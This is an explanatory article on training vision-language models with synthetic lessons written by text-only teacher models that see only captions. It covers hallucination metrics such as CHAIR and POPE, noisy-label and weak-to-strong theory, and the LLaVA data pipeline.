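# Synthetic training data from teacher models that see only a description of the task

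## What is a teacher with a degraded view, and why would anyone use one?

Developers often train one AI model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In many such pipelines, the teacher sees only a description of what it is writing about. Suppose a language model is given the caption "a man rides a bike" and asked to write a conversation about the photograph. It writes a question about what the man is doing, an answer that he is cycling, a question about his safety, and an answer that mentions his helmet. The developer then pairs this conversation with the photograph and uses both to train a student that can take images as input. The caption didn't mention a helmet, and the photograph may not show one.

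In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) made the training conversations for LLaVA, an early vision-language model, in roughly this way, and told the text-only teacher to answer "as you are seeing the image". Such data are synthetic. In *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, Li, Sun and Deng (2026) use that word for any training signal from an automated pipeline, and add that synthetic does not mean fake. Indeed, every sentence about the cyclist could be right, though the teacher had no way to check.

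### From a description to a training pair

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Supervised fine-tuning changes those probabilities by example. The developer supplies an input and a target text, and the training software adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the target becomes more probable given the input. Over a dataset of inputs x and targets y, training maximises the average of

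log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the student gives to y after receiving x. The tokens of "helmet" enter this sum on the same terms as the tokens of "bike". No part of the formula depends on whether y is true of x.

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. It has three parts: an encoder that turns the image into numerical features, a language model, and a network that connects the two (Li, Du and colleagues, *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, 2023). Developers usually train the encoder and the language model separately, then align them on images with captions, then fine-tune the whole model on questions and instructions about images. The conversation about the cyclist would be used in the fine-tuning step.

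Let the student's input be x, which in the example is the photograph. A person or a program turns x into a description z = g(x), the caption. The teacher writes a text y from z. The developer then leaves z out and keeps (x, y) as the training pair, so the student learns to produce y from x even though the teacher wrote it from z.

The view is degraded when g discards information that the student will have. Thousands of different photographs fit "a man rides a bike", and from that caption alone the teacher has no basis for writing differently about any two of them. The function notation slightly oversimplifies real data, though. People describe the same picture differently. Liu and colleagues reproduce five captions for one photograph, and the vehicle is described as an SUV in one and a van in another. A caption can also contain information that the picture doesn't, such as the name of a cyclist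 in a newspaper photograph whom nobody could identify from the pixels.

The same scheme covers several kinds of description.

| Description z | Student's input x | What tends to go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | An image | Small objects, exact positions, anything the captioner found too dull to mention |
| Transcript | A sound recording | Tone, pauses, background noise |
| Log | A running computer, website or tool | Any part of the system's state that nobody recorded |
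| Summary | A full document | Details, exceptions, exact wording |

### Inventions, omissions and two ways of counting errors

A statement in y is grounded if the student's actual input x supports it, and a hallucination if x does not. It is an invention if the teacher added it and the description z does not support it. The helmet is therefore an invention whatever the photograph shows. The statement is grounded, by luck, if the man is wearing a helmet, and a hallucination if he is not. A teacher can also pass on a hallucination without inventing anything. If the captioner mistook a scooter for a bike and the teacher repeats "bike", the student trains on a false sentence that the description supports.

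If the image also shows a dog beside the bike but the caption doesn't mention it, the conversation won't mention it either. The dog is then an omission, something in x that is missing from the training data because it was missing from z. No sentence in the data is false, so checking each sentence will find nothing wrong.

An image can't always show whether a statement about it is true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls a described object an intrinsic hallucination if the image rules it out, and an extrinsic hallucination if the image can't settle whether it exists. The distinction also applies to statements about things other than objects. "He is cycling to work" may well be true, but a photograph of a man on a bike does not support it.

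Researchers have two standard measures for object hallucinations. CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), comes in two versions:

CHAIR_i = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = sentences with a hallucinated object / all sentences

In their example, a captioning model describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the photograph has no bench. One of the three objects it mentions is false, so CHAIR_i is 0.33, and the only sentence contains a false object, so CHAIR_s is 1.00. Another model's caption ended at the phone and scored zero on both. The caption with the bench still scored higher on CIDEr, a common measure of similarity to human-written captions, with 0.87 against 0.54 for the accurate one.

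To compute CHAIR, software finds the object words in a caption, maps synonyms onto 80 categories from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs ("player" counts as "person"), and checks each one against a list of what the image contains. Rohrbach and colleagues built that list from the objects that annotators had outlined in the image and the objects that people mentioned in their own captions. When they used either source alone, some objects that were in the image were counted as hallucinations.

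The CHAIR score depends on how much a model writes. Li and colleagues asked several vision-language models for captions using two nearly synonymous prompts, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". mPLUG-Owl's CHAIR_s went from 25.4% to 76.8% as its captions nearly tripled in length. The unit of counting has also changed. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) allows captions of up to 512 tokens and counts each whole caption once, so a single false object counts against an entire paragraph. CHAIR figures from different set-ups are therefore hard to compare.

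CHAIR also doesn't measure omissions, so a caption that names one real object and nothing else gets a perfect score of zero. For this reason, *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports CHAIR alongside recall, the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions.

Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid the dependence on length and wording. It replaces captions with yes-or-no questions. For example, the model sees a photograph of a dining table with no chair and has to answer "Is there a chair in the image?" A yes counts as a hallucination.

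Half of POPE's questions concern objects that are present in the picture. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways: at random, from the objects most common in the whole dataset, or from the objects that most often appear alongside what is in the picture. The third way is called adversarial, and it might pick a chair for a picture of a dining table. Because half the objects are present, a model that always answers yes scores 50%. On the random version, a 2023 model called MultiModal-GPT answered yes to almost every question, so it recognised every object that was present but got only 50.03% of the questions right. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) still uses POPE, and adds a second test of the same form with three absent objects for each present one, where always answering yes would score 25%.

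Researchers mostly apply both measures to a trained student, although CHAIR works just as well on the text of a training set. Both cover only the presence of objects, so they miss a wrong colour, a wrong count and the trip to work.

### Weak teachers and better-informed teachers

A teacher with a degraded view lacks information, which is different from lacking skill. Suppose a small vision-language model receives the photograph itself and writes that the man is riding a horse. That is a lack of skill, because a better model would get it right from the same photograph. A text-only teacher can be the strongest reasoner available and still not know about the dog if the caption leaves it out. More skill may give it a better idea of how often cyclists wear helmets, or make it more careful about mentioning helmets at all, but it cannot supply the missing details. One way to tell the two problems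 apart is to give the teacher the full input x and ask again. If the error goes away, the degraded view caused it.

Robotics has the opposite arrangement, in which the teacher has more information than the student. Engineers often train a teacher inside a physics simulation, where it receives exact values for things like friction and the height of the ground under each foot. They then train a student, which has only a camera and joint sensors, to copy the teacher. The teacher may step around a patch of ice that the student's camera does not show, and the student then has to imitate a move whose reason is missing from its own input. With captions, the teacher lacks information that the student has, so it never mentions the dog that the student can see in the image. One dataset can contain both faults, because the newspaper caption that names the cyclist trains a student to name people it has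 no way of recognising.

### Why developers use one, and what has changed

In early 2023, the simplest reason to use such a teacher was that outside researchers could generally send only text to GPT-4, the best available model for writing the data. OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-4's image input that March, but when Liu and colleagues wanted to compare LLaVA with GPT-4 on images, they copied GPT-4's answers from OpenAI's own report. Captioned images were also plentiful, while conversations about images were scarce. Paying people to write those conversations was slow, and the task was hard to specify. Captions are also short, so a teacher can process many of them for little money.

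Training data for agents, which are models that act through tools and websites, is hard to collect in real environments. Websites have to load, software projects have to install and run their tests, purchases spend real money, and someone or something must restore the starting state after each attempt. A teacher that writes from logs avoids these problems, as does a simulator, which is a language model that makes up the replies of the tool or website.

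The first of these reasons mostly no longer applies to images. The product pages *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, *GPT-6 Astra (max)* and *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, list both text and images as input for leading models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released in autumn 2026. A developer who wants lessons about photographs can now show the teacher the photographs. The lessons can still contain errors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the areas where the new models improved, which suggests that their predecessors still misread some pictures. Those errors come from a weak teacher, and better models can remove them.

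Some developers have a reason to prefer an open teacher, because the large developers' terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. At least one prominent family of open models was slow to add image input. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its main models, added it to V4-Flash only on 21 August 2026, in an experimental version, according to 爱范儿's *突发|DeepSeek 多模态模型上新，鲸鱼终于开天眼了* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen family had offered open vision-language models for years by then, so a developer who still chose a text-only open teacher probably did so for its reasoning.

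It is less clear whether these models accept audio, because none of the three product pages lists it as an input. The omission is weak evidence about what the companies can do, since earlier Gemini models accepted audio. But a developer who wants one of these models to write lessons about recordings may still have to start from a transcript.

Cost is now a weaker reason to use a blind teacher for single images, but it is still a good reason for long recordings. Providers convert an image into tokens and bill them together with the text, as DeepSeek's *Vision* explains for its own model. At Anthropic's price for Claude Fable 5.2, $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, a conversation of 500 tokens costs two cents to write. If a photograph takes 1,000 tokens, reading it adds 0.8 cents. For 100,000 photographs, that comes to $2,000 for writing the conversations and $800 for reading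 the images, not counting any reasoning tokens. Few serious projects would accept a blind teacher to save $800. But at 1,000 tokens a frame and one frame a second, an hour of video takes 3.6 million tokens, which costs about $29 to read and is more than three times what the model can take in at once.

Existing annotations are still useful, but they are no longer a reason to withhold the image, since a developer can give the teacher both the caption and the photograph. Running real environments is still slow and risky, because improving the teacher's vision does not make a test suite finish sooner or a payment reversible. Sometimes only the description survives. If a company kept the transcripts of its calls but deleted the recordings, or kept the logs of a system it has since switched off, no teacher can use the original.

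## What can a student learn from a teacher that sees less than it does?

A student can be either more or less accurate than a teacher with a degraded view, and in simple cases one can calculate which. The calculation starts from an ideal student, which has unlimited training data and can represent any relation between photographs and texts.

### What a perfect imitator learns

For a photograph x, the captioner writes the description z with probability p(z | x), and the teacher then writes the text y with probability p_T(y | z). The teacher never uses x itself, so the probability that y ends up as the training text for x is

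q(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p_T(y | z)

Training maximises the average of log π(y | x), and that average is highest when π equals q. Any other π falls short by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and π, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are the same. A perfect imitator therefore learns q. If every photograph has one fixed description g(x), the sum has a single term and

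q(y | x) = p_T(y | g(x))

A teacher that sees only captions produces the same distribution of texts for two photographs with the same caption, even if the student could easily tell them apart. When captions vary, the student learns an average over all the captions that a photograph might have received, which is how it can outperform its teacher.

### The information bound

Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Since the text depends on the photograph only through the description, the data-processing inequality applies:

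I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z)

The proof splits the information that Z and Y jointly carry about X in two ways:

I(X;Z) + I(X;Y | Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z | Y)

The term I(X;Y | Z) is zero because the teacher's text contains no information about the photograph beyond what is in the caption. The term I(X;Z | Y) cannot be negative, so I(X;Y) is at most I(X;Z). A more capable teacher or a longer text does not change this limit. Li and colleagues apply the same argument to models that train repeatedly on their own output, and conclude that such a loop can gain information about its task only from an outside signal, such as a program that tests the answers. For a text-only teacher, a check against the photograph would be such a signal.

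The inequality limits what the text conveys about the photograph, but not what the student can report about it, because the student also has the photograph.

It also assumes unlimited computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that, by this measure, AlphaZero learned next to nothing when it reached superhuman play from the rules of its games alone, since the rules are short. The paper proposes measuring epiplexity instead, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and shows that computation alone can increase it. Suppose a caption gives the time on a station clock as 9:25 and the departure of the next train as 9:40. If the teacher writes that the passengers have fifteen minutes to wait, it adds no information about the photograph, but a student that cannot yet do the subtraction may learn how. The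 student can gain reasoning, vocabulary and general knowledge this way, but it cannot learn whether the station has a bench if the caption leaves that out. The paper also cautions that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure will help with any particular task.

### The kitchen clock

Suppose 40% of the kitchens in a collection of photographs contain a clock. When there is a clock, the captioner mentions it with probability m, and captioners never mention a clock that isn't there. The teacher reads the caption and answers the question "Is there a clock?" It always answers yes if the caption mentions a clock, and otherwise answers yes with probability r, its guess rate. For now, both the captioners' omissions and the teacher's guesses are purely random.

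The imitation formula then gives the student's two probabilities:

q(yes | clock) = m + (1 − m)r

q(yes | no clock) = r

Suppose the student can recognise clocks and always gives its most likely answer, so it answers yes when the probability of yes is above one half.

If m = 0.5 and r = 0.6, the student gives yes a probability of 0.8 in kitchens with a clock and 0.6 in kitchens without one. It therefore answers yes every time and is right in 40% of kitchens, while the teacher is right in 56%. A teacher that reasoned correctly but believed 75% of kitchens had clocks would have a guess rate of exactly 0.6, so the rate need not come from carelessness.

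A teacher that knew the true figure of 40% would guess less often. Among kitchens whose captions don't mention a clock, the share that have one is

0.4(1 − m) / (1 − 0.4m)

which is 0.25 when m = 0.5. This is the calibrated rate. If the teacher uses it, the student's probabilities of yes become 0.625 with a clock and 0.25 without, and its likeliest answer is right in every kitchen. The teacher is right in only 70%.

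If the captions mention one clock in ten, the calibrated rate rises to 0.375. The student's probabilities are then 0.4375 and 0.375, both below 0.5, so it never mentions a clock.

| Clocks mentioned (m) | Guess rate (r) | q(yes), clock | q(yes), no clock | Teacher right | Student right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 56% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 70% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.4375 | 0.375 | 55% | 60% |

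The student is always right once the captions mention more than a quarter of the clocks if the teacher is calibrated, or more than half if the teacher never guesses. A little guessing helps this student because calibrated guesses push the probability of yes above one half in kitchens with a clock and leave it below one half in the rest. This benefit is peculiar to yes-or-no questions with a cut-off at one half, so it isn't a good reason to encourage teachers to make things up in general.

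The middle row is consistent with the information bound. In that row, a caption carries 0.32 bits about whether the kitchen has a clock, the teacher's answer carries 0.10 bits, and the student's answer carries 0.97 bits, the maximum possible. The student's extra information comes from the photograph. The teacher's answers only had to be right often enough, over many kitchens, to show the student which visible object goes with "yes".

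### Which errors average out

In that middle row, the teacher is wrong in 30% of the kitchens and the student in none. Suppose instead that half of the clocks are large and half are small, and the captioners mention every large clock and no small ones. Both m and the guess rate are unchanged, so the teacher is still wrong in 30% of the kitchens. But the student can see how big a clock is, so its probability of yes is now 1 for large clocks, 0.25 for small ones and 0.25 for kitchens with none. It answers no whenever the clock is small, and is right in 80% of kitchens. Counting the teacher's wrong answers would not distinguish the two datasets.

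Teacher errors unrelated to the student's input average out as long as the correct answer stays the most common one, but the student learns any errors it can predict from its input. These include details the teacher invents. If the teacher always takes "old-fashioned kitchen" in a caption to imply a clock, the student learns to report clocks in old-fashioned kitchens that have none. The first row of the table is another example, since a teacher that says yes in most clockless kitchens is making a predictable error.

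Li and colleagues observed both outcomes when training models with automated judges. One judge scored 1,000 answers against a list of requirements, 16 times each, and its verdicts on every requirement stayed the same for only 24% of the answers. A model trained on its scores still improved, even on unfamiliar tasks, and Li and colleagues attribute this to the disagreements cancelling out. In another project, they trained a judge on correct solutions that all came from one family of models and incorrect ones that all came from another. The judge learned to recognise length and style, and its accuracy on a balanced test stopped improving until they rebalanced the sources. These are brief accounts of their own ongoing work, so they illustrate the two outcomes but don't measure how common either is.

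### Noisy labels and two views

The oldest theory behind this is about random labelling mistakes. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching every traveller, and who sometimes overlooks a hidden stash. They assume that each label is wrong with the same probability η, independently of all the others, and that η is below one half. The learner picks, from a finite list of rules, the one that disagrees least often with the labels. A rule whose true error rate is d disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate

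d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The correct rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with the labels least often, at the rate η. With enough examples the learner will find it, or one close to it. The bound on the number of examples needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², so it is 25 times as large when 40% of the labels are wrong as when all of them are correct, and no number of examples is enough when half are wrong.

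The result depends on the errors being random. Angluin and Laird contrast it with earlier work in which an adversary corrupts some of the examples. In that setting, a wide range of problems become impossible to learn once the share of corrupted examples reaches the learner's target error rate. A captioner who skips small clocks isn't trying to mislead the student, but more photographs still won't correct the student, because the captions all fit the same wrong rule.

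Angluin and Laird's model has one error rate, but the clock example has two. The teacher wrongly answers no for a share α = (1 − m)(1 − r) of kitchens with a clock, and wrongly answers yes for a share β = r of kitchens without one. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, prove that anything learnable with one error rate is also learnable with two, as long as α + β is below 1. For the clocks, α + β = 1 − m(1 − r), which is below 1 whenever the captions mention some clocks and the teacher doesn't always answer yes. All three datasets in the table therefore contain enough information to learn about clocks, and the student fails in two of the rows only because it imitates the teacher's answers without correcting for the errors.

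The proof contains a remedy. In the first row, where α is 0.2 and β is 0.6, changing a random two in every seven yes answers to no makes both rates 3/7, or about 43%. The correct answer is then the more common one in both types of kitchen, so a student trained on the altered data is right every time. Accepting a yes only when the original student gives it a probability above 0.7 would work equally well. However, the developer has to know the error rates, or try several corrections and compare them on a separate test set, as Blum and Mitchell suggest, and both options require someone to look at some of the kitchens.

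Blum and Mitchell mainly study co-training, in which two models look at different parts of the same example and label data for each other. In their experiment, both models identified the home pages of university courses, one using the words on the page and the other using the words in links pointing to it. With 12 labelled pages and several hundred unlabelled ones, co-training cut the page model's error rate from 12.9% to 6.2%, and the link model's from 12.4% to 11.6%.

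Their theory assumes that either view alone is enough to classify the page, and that the two views are independent once the correct label is known. A caption that omits the clock violates the first assumption, but the half of the proof that concerns the student needs only a photograph that shows the answer and a caption that predicts it somewhat better than chance. The independence assumption matters more. It requires that, among kitchens with clocks, nothing else in the photograph affects whether the teacher says yes. This fails because the teacher's answer also depends on how small the clock is and whether the kitchen is old-fashioned. Blum and Mitchell call the assumption "somewhat plausible" for web pages, but add that their own theorem is a reason to doubt it, since the theorem makes learning from unlabelled pages look remarkably easy.

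Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, restate the result in terms of how often the student disagrees with the teacher. If the teacher is wrong on a share α of one class, and the student disagrees with the teacher on a share D of it, then under these assumptions the student's true error is at most (D − α)/(1 − 2α). In the middle row of the table, the student disagrees with the teacher about 37.5% of the kitchens with clocks, and the formula gives an error of zero. A developer who measured success by agreement with the teacher would count those correct answers as mistakes.

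### Teachers whose errors are not random

When a model or a fixed rule produces the labels, the errors may not be random, as Lang and colleagues stress. Such a teacher would get the same inputs wrong every time. Its errors are then predictable, in principle, from the full input, so it would seem that a capable student should learn them all.

A student can outperform the weaker teacher that labelled its data, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) cites the 2023 experiment by Burns and colleagues that introduced the term. In that experiment, a model at the level of GPT-4 learned from one at the level of GPT-2 and recovered a substantial part of the gap between them. Most of this research concerns teachers that lack skill but receive the same input as the student, so its results apply only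 partly to teachers that lack information.

Lang and colleagues' own experiment is closer to a degraded view. Their teacher was a rule that labelled a film review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and left the review unlabelled if the counts were equal. The student was a simple classifier that worked from a numerical summary of the whole review. On the negative reviews that the rule labelled, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student, in the worst of five training runs, 4%. The student did not improve on the rule for positive reviews, where the rule was wrong on 33% and the student on 35%. On reviews that the rule left unlabelled, the student's worst error rates were 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones.

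Their explanation is that a student corrects the teacher's mistakes when it cannot fit them without making errors elsewhere. Most mislabelled reviews have close paraphrases with correct labels, and a student that treats paraphrases alike cannot match the teacher's labels on both. A student that only counted words could have copied the rule exactly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". So whether the student learns a predictable error depends on how easily it can represent the pattern. A vision-language model can probably represent "old-fashioned kitchen" about as easily as "clock", so it is likely to learn the invented clocks.

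Another explanation is close to the averaging in the clock example. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) show in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* that the expected gap between the teacher's error and the student's depends on how far the two disagree. They find that the student is more likely to improve on the teacher when it approximates the teacher's posterior mean, which is roughly what remains of the teacher's predictions after random variation averages out. To apply this to the clocks, we can score yes as 1 and no as 0 and measure squared error. In the middle row, the teacher's average error is 0.30. A student that reports its probability of yes has an error of 0.094, and its average squared disagreement with the teacher is 0.206, exactly the difference between the two errors. In the first row the error also falls, from 0.44 to 0.23, although the student's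 yes-or-no answers there are worse than the teacher's. This can happen because averaging removes the random part of the error but leaves the bias, which can be large enough to make the wrong answer the most likely one.

More data does not always help. Zeinalpour and Najafi study a teacher and a student of the same capacity, both fitted by linear regression, where the student learns only from the teacher's predictions on new inputs. The student does better than the teacher only for certain numbers of examples, often a single intermediate range. It learns too little from too few examples and reproduces the teacher's mistakes when given too many. They note that Busbridge and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, find a related effect in a small neural network with plentiful data, where the student corrects the teacher's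 labels early in training but can get worse with further training.

The effect of adding more captioned photographs therefore depends on where the errors come from. If different people write the captions and vary in what they mention, more photographs average out more of that variation. If one program captions every photograph in the same way, what it omits depends only on the image, so more photographs make it easier for the student to learn the same omissions.

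The theoretical gains can be large. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) identifies conditions under which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so that cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to a hundredth. It also identifies conditions under which there is no improvement. The teacher in this model receives the whole input and is weak because its network is narrow, so the result gives little reason to expect that a student can make up for a clock that the caption left out.

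The teacher's own base rate is more relevant. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers data with misleading regularities, which hold for most examples but fail for a minority group. Its main theorem guarantees that one part of the student's error won't exceed the teacher's if the minority group makes up the same share of the teacher's training data as of the data the teacher labels. The teacher whose base rate for clocks in kitchens was 75%, when the rate in the collection was 40%, had a similar mismatch. A text-only teacher is especially prone to this mismatch because it learned how common things are from text, where people tend to mention what they find worth mentioning.

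### How real training departs from the ideal

Real datasets are finite, so wrong answers can outnumber right ones by chance. In the middle row of the table, 62.5% of the answers about kitchens with clocks are yes. A student with only 25 such kitchens to learn from would have about a one in ten chance of seeing more wrong answers than right ones. With 100 kitchens, the chance is below one in a hundred. But even a dataset with millions of photographs may contain only a few examples of a rare object, and a large network that trains on them repeatedly can memorise the individual answers, including the mistakes.

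The student also starts with its own knowledge and limitations. If its image encoder already distinguishes clocks well, it can learn the right pattern from few examples. But if the encoder loses small objects, the student averages over all the kitchens it can't tell apart. A student that couldn't detect clocks at all would correctly learn from a calibrated teacher that 40% of kitchens have one, but couldn't tell which ones.

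The student's accuracy also depends on how it picks its answers. A perfect imitator that samples answers according to its probabilities is right exactly as often as the teacher, so the student in the middle row would fall from 100% to 70%. Its advantage over the teacher came entirely from choosing the most likely answer. That choice is harder in free text, because the student can say there is a clock in dozens of wordings, say there isn't one, or write about something else. The most likely next word may therefore not belong to the most likely claim about the kitchen.

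Finally, developers rarely train on one teacher's output alone. Li and Zou's *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) analyses a student that learns from real inputs, some labelled correctly and some labelled by a biased teacher. If the training mixes the two at random and the teacher supplies a fixed share p of the labels, the student's error levels off above zero, at an amount proportional to p², however much data there is. A dataset that is half synthetic therefore leaves about a quarter of the error that a purely synthetic one would. This remaining error can be higher for larger models, because they fit the teacher's bias more completely. If the student trains on the synthetic data first and the real data afterwards, this limit disappears, and the synthetic stage helps whenever it gives the student a better starting point for the real data.

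For a yes-or-no question, mixing some correct answers in with the teacher's may be enough. In the first row of the table, replacing a random selection of slightly more than a sixth of the teacher's answers with correct ones brings the probability of yes in kitchens without a clock below one half. The student's most likely answer is then right in every case, although it still gives an absent clock a probability of nearly 50%. The correct answers have to look like the teacher's, because if their format differs, the student can learn to be accurate in that format and keep imitating the teacher in the other.

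## How does a model that cannot see write lessons about pictures?

In 2023, Liu and colleagues made LLaVA's training data from COCO photographs. Annotators had already written five captions for each photograph and drawn boxes around the common objects. Liu and colleagues represented each box as a line of text, such as "person: [0.681, 0.242, 0.774, 0.694]", which gives the object's name and two opposite corners of its box as fractions of the picture's width and height. The captions give the teacher the gist of the scene, and the boxes let it count objects and locate them.

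The request to text-only GPT-4 consisted of instructions, a few worked examples, and the description of a new photograph, in that order. Liu and colleagues wrote the examples by hand and added no other human annotation. The instructions told GPT-4 that it was seeing an image and asked for questions about the kinds of objects, their number, actions and positions, along with some broader questions about background knowledge. Each question had to have a definite answer, which meant that the answer was visible in the image or that one could tell with confidence that the thing asked about was absent.

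A caption is rarely enough to be that confident that something is absent from a picture. One handwritten example does support its answer that no other skiers are visible, because the caption mentions "a single person skiing". But the same example includes a question about whether the skiing is cross-country or downhill. The answer is an admission that the photo cannot settle it, followed by a guess of cross-country based on a trail sign. The examples therefore showed GPT-4 how to make an educated guess, which the instructions had forbidden.

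Liu and colleagues print the full output for one photograph, in which people load luggage into an SUV in an underground garage. Most of GPT-4's description agrees with the captions, but two details look wrong when compared with the boxes. GPT-4 counts two backpacks and two suitcases, but one backpack and one suitcase have almost identical boxes and are probably a single bag that the input mistakenly labels twice. GPT-4 also misreads the coordinates it was given, placing one of the three other cars behind the SUV and to the left, although all three boxes lie at or beyond the SUV's right-hand edge.

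The finished dataset has 158,000 samples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers to reasoning questions. The reasoning answers, nearly half of the total, depend more on general knowledge than on fine visual detail. For the garage, the reasoning question is what challenges the people face, and the answer is mostly common sense about fitting a lot of luggage into a car.

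Liu and colleagues trained the model in the usual two stages, alignment and then fine-tuning, and kept the encoder fixed in both. In the first stage, they trained only the connector, on 595,000 captioned pictures from the web. In the second, they trained the connector and the language model on the 158,000 samples, which took ten hours on eight graphics processors.

### A judge that could not see either

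LLaVA's main result was a score of 85.1% relative to GPT-4. Liu and colleagues picked 30 COCO photographs and used the same pipeline to write three questions about each. LLaVA answered from the photograph, and text-only GPT-4 wrote a reference answer from the captions and boxes. Text-only GPT-4 then used the question, captions and boxes to rate both answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. The 85.1% compares LLaVA's ratings with those of the reference answers.

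This judge could catch an answer that contradicted the captions, but it could not check anything the captions left out. If LLaVA correctly mentioned a dog that no captioner had noted, the judge had no more evidence for that dog than for an invented one. The score therefore measures how close LLaVA came to answering as its teacher would, and is a much weaker measure of how often its answers were true. LLaVA did best on reasoning questions, at 96.5%, and worst on detailed descriptions, at 75.3%.

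The judge is more useful for comparing versions of LLaVA, since its blind spots are the same for all of them. A version that skipped the second training stage scored 21.5%, and one trained only on the conversations scored 73.8%. The synthetic lessons taught the model to respond to questions in a helpful form, and the descriptions and reasoning samples helped further.

Liu and colleagues also built a harder test, LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild), with 60 questions about 24 varied images. For this test, people wrote very detailed image descriptions for the judge. LLaVA scored 67.3%, against 38.1% for BLIP-2, an earlier vision-language model. Even these descriptions have gaps. Liu and colleagues report that LLaVA wrongly identified strawberry yogurt in a fridge that held yogurt and, separately, strawberries. The judge's description lists one yogurt's flavour as unknown, so a judge relying on it could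 not have ruled out strawberry.

### Why caption-written lessons work at all

These 158,000 samples alone would teach a student very little about images, but LLaVA's encoder had already learned from a huge collection of images with text, and its language model had already learned what a garage is and why people pack cars. LLaVA could name Elon Musk in a photograph, although he didn't appear in the training data for either stage.

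In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) studied how the second stage changes several vision-language models. They compared a model's internal activity when a question came with an image and when the same question came with a caption instead. Fine-tuning made the two more similar, mostly in the middle layers, where the language model represents meaning. They also trained a LLaVA model by updating only the connector and the language model's middle layers, and it kept 98.9% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

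This suggests that the lessons mainly connect image features to concepts the language model already has. If so, a sentence about a bicycle can be useful even if it leaves out most of the photograph, as long as the photograph shows a bicycle. Palacios and colleagues did not compare text-only teachers with image-seeing ones, so their results only make this explanation plausible.

A teacher model that cannot see the picture can also often guess correctly from general knowledge. On ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test of school science, text-only GPT-4 correctly answered 71% of the questions that came with an image, without receiving the image. One of these questions showed a rocking chair. LLaVA, which received the picture, answered that the chair's seat and back were silk, while GPT-4 chose wood because rocking chairs are usually made of wood.

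### What changes when the teacher can see

When OpenAI opened GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to outside developers, researchers could test how much it helped for the teacher to see the pictures. In *To See is to Believe*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4V 110,000 COCO photographs, along with object boxes from LVIS, a more detailed set of annotations for the same pictures. GPT-4V wrote a conversation and a description for each photograph, producing a dataset called LVIS-Instruct4V. Wang and colleagues then took the training data for LLaVA-1.5, the successor to LLaVA, and replaced the part that text-only GPT-4 had written with the new conversations, keeping the student model's design the same.

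The table gives the results for students with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. MM-Vet is a test with open-ended questions, and GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer.

| Student | Who wrote the synthetic lessons | LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) | MM-Vet | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Text-only GPT-4 | 63.4 | 30.5 | 85.9 |
| 7B | GPT-4V | 70.4 | 34.6 | 84.0 |
| 7B | Both | 67.0 | 31.5 | 86.0 |
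| 13B | Text-only GPT-4 | 70.7 | 35.4 | 85.9 |
| 13B | GPT-4V | 76.7 | 40.2 | 85.3 |
| 13B | Both | 71.3 | 37.4 | 86.0 |

With GPT-4V as the teacher, both students did better on open-ended questions and slightly worse on POPE, the yes-or-no test for objects. The 13B student's 0.6-point drop could be chance, but the 7B student dropped 1.9 points. Across the eleven tests Wang and colleagues ran, the 13B student improved on eight and got worse on three.

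The student of the teacher that can see is no better at telling whether a chair is in the picture than the student of text-only GPT-4. POPE's questions cover common objects of the kinds that COCO's annotators had boxed, and text-only GPT-4 was given those boxes, so it lacked little of the information relevant to this test. Both students also trained on about half a million examples from other sources, many of them short answers to questions about images, which would have taught much of what POPE tests.

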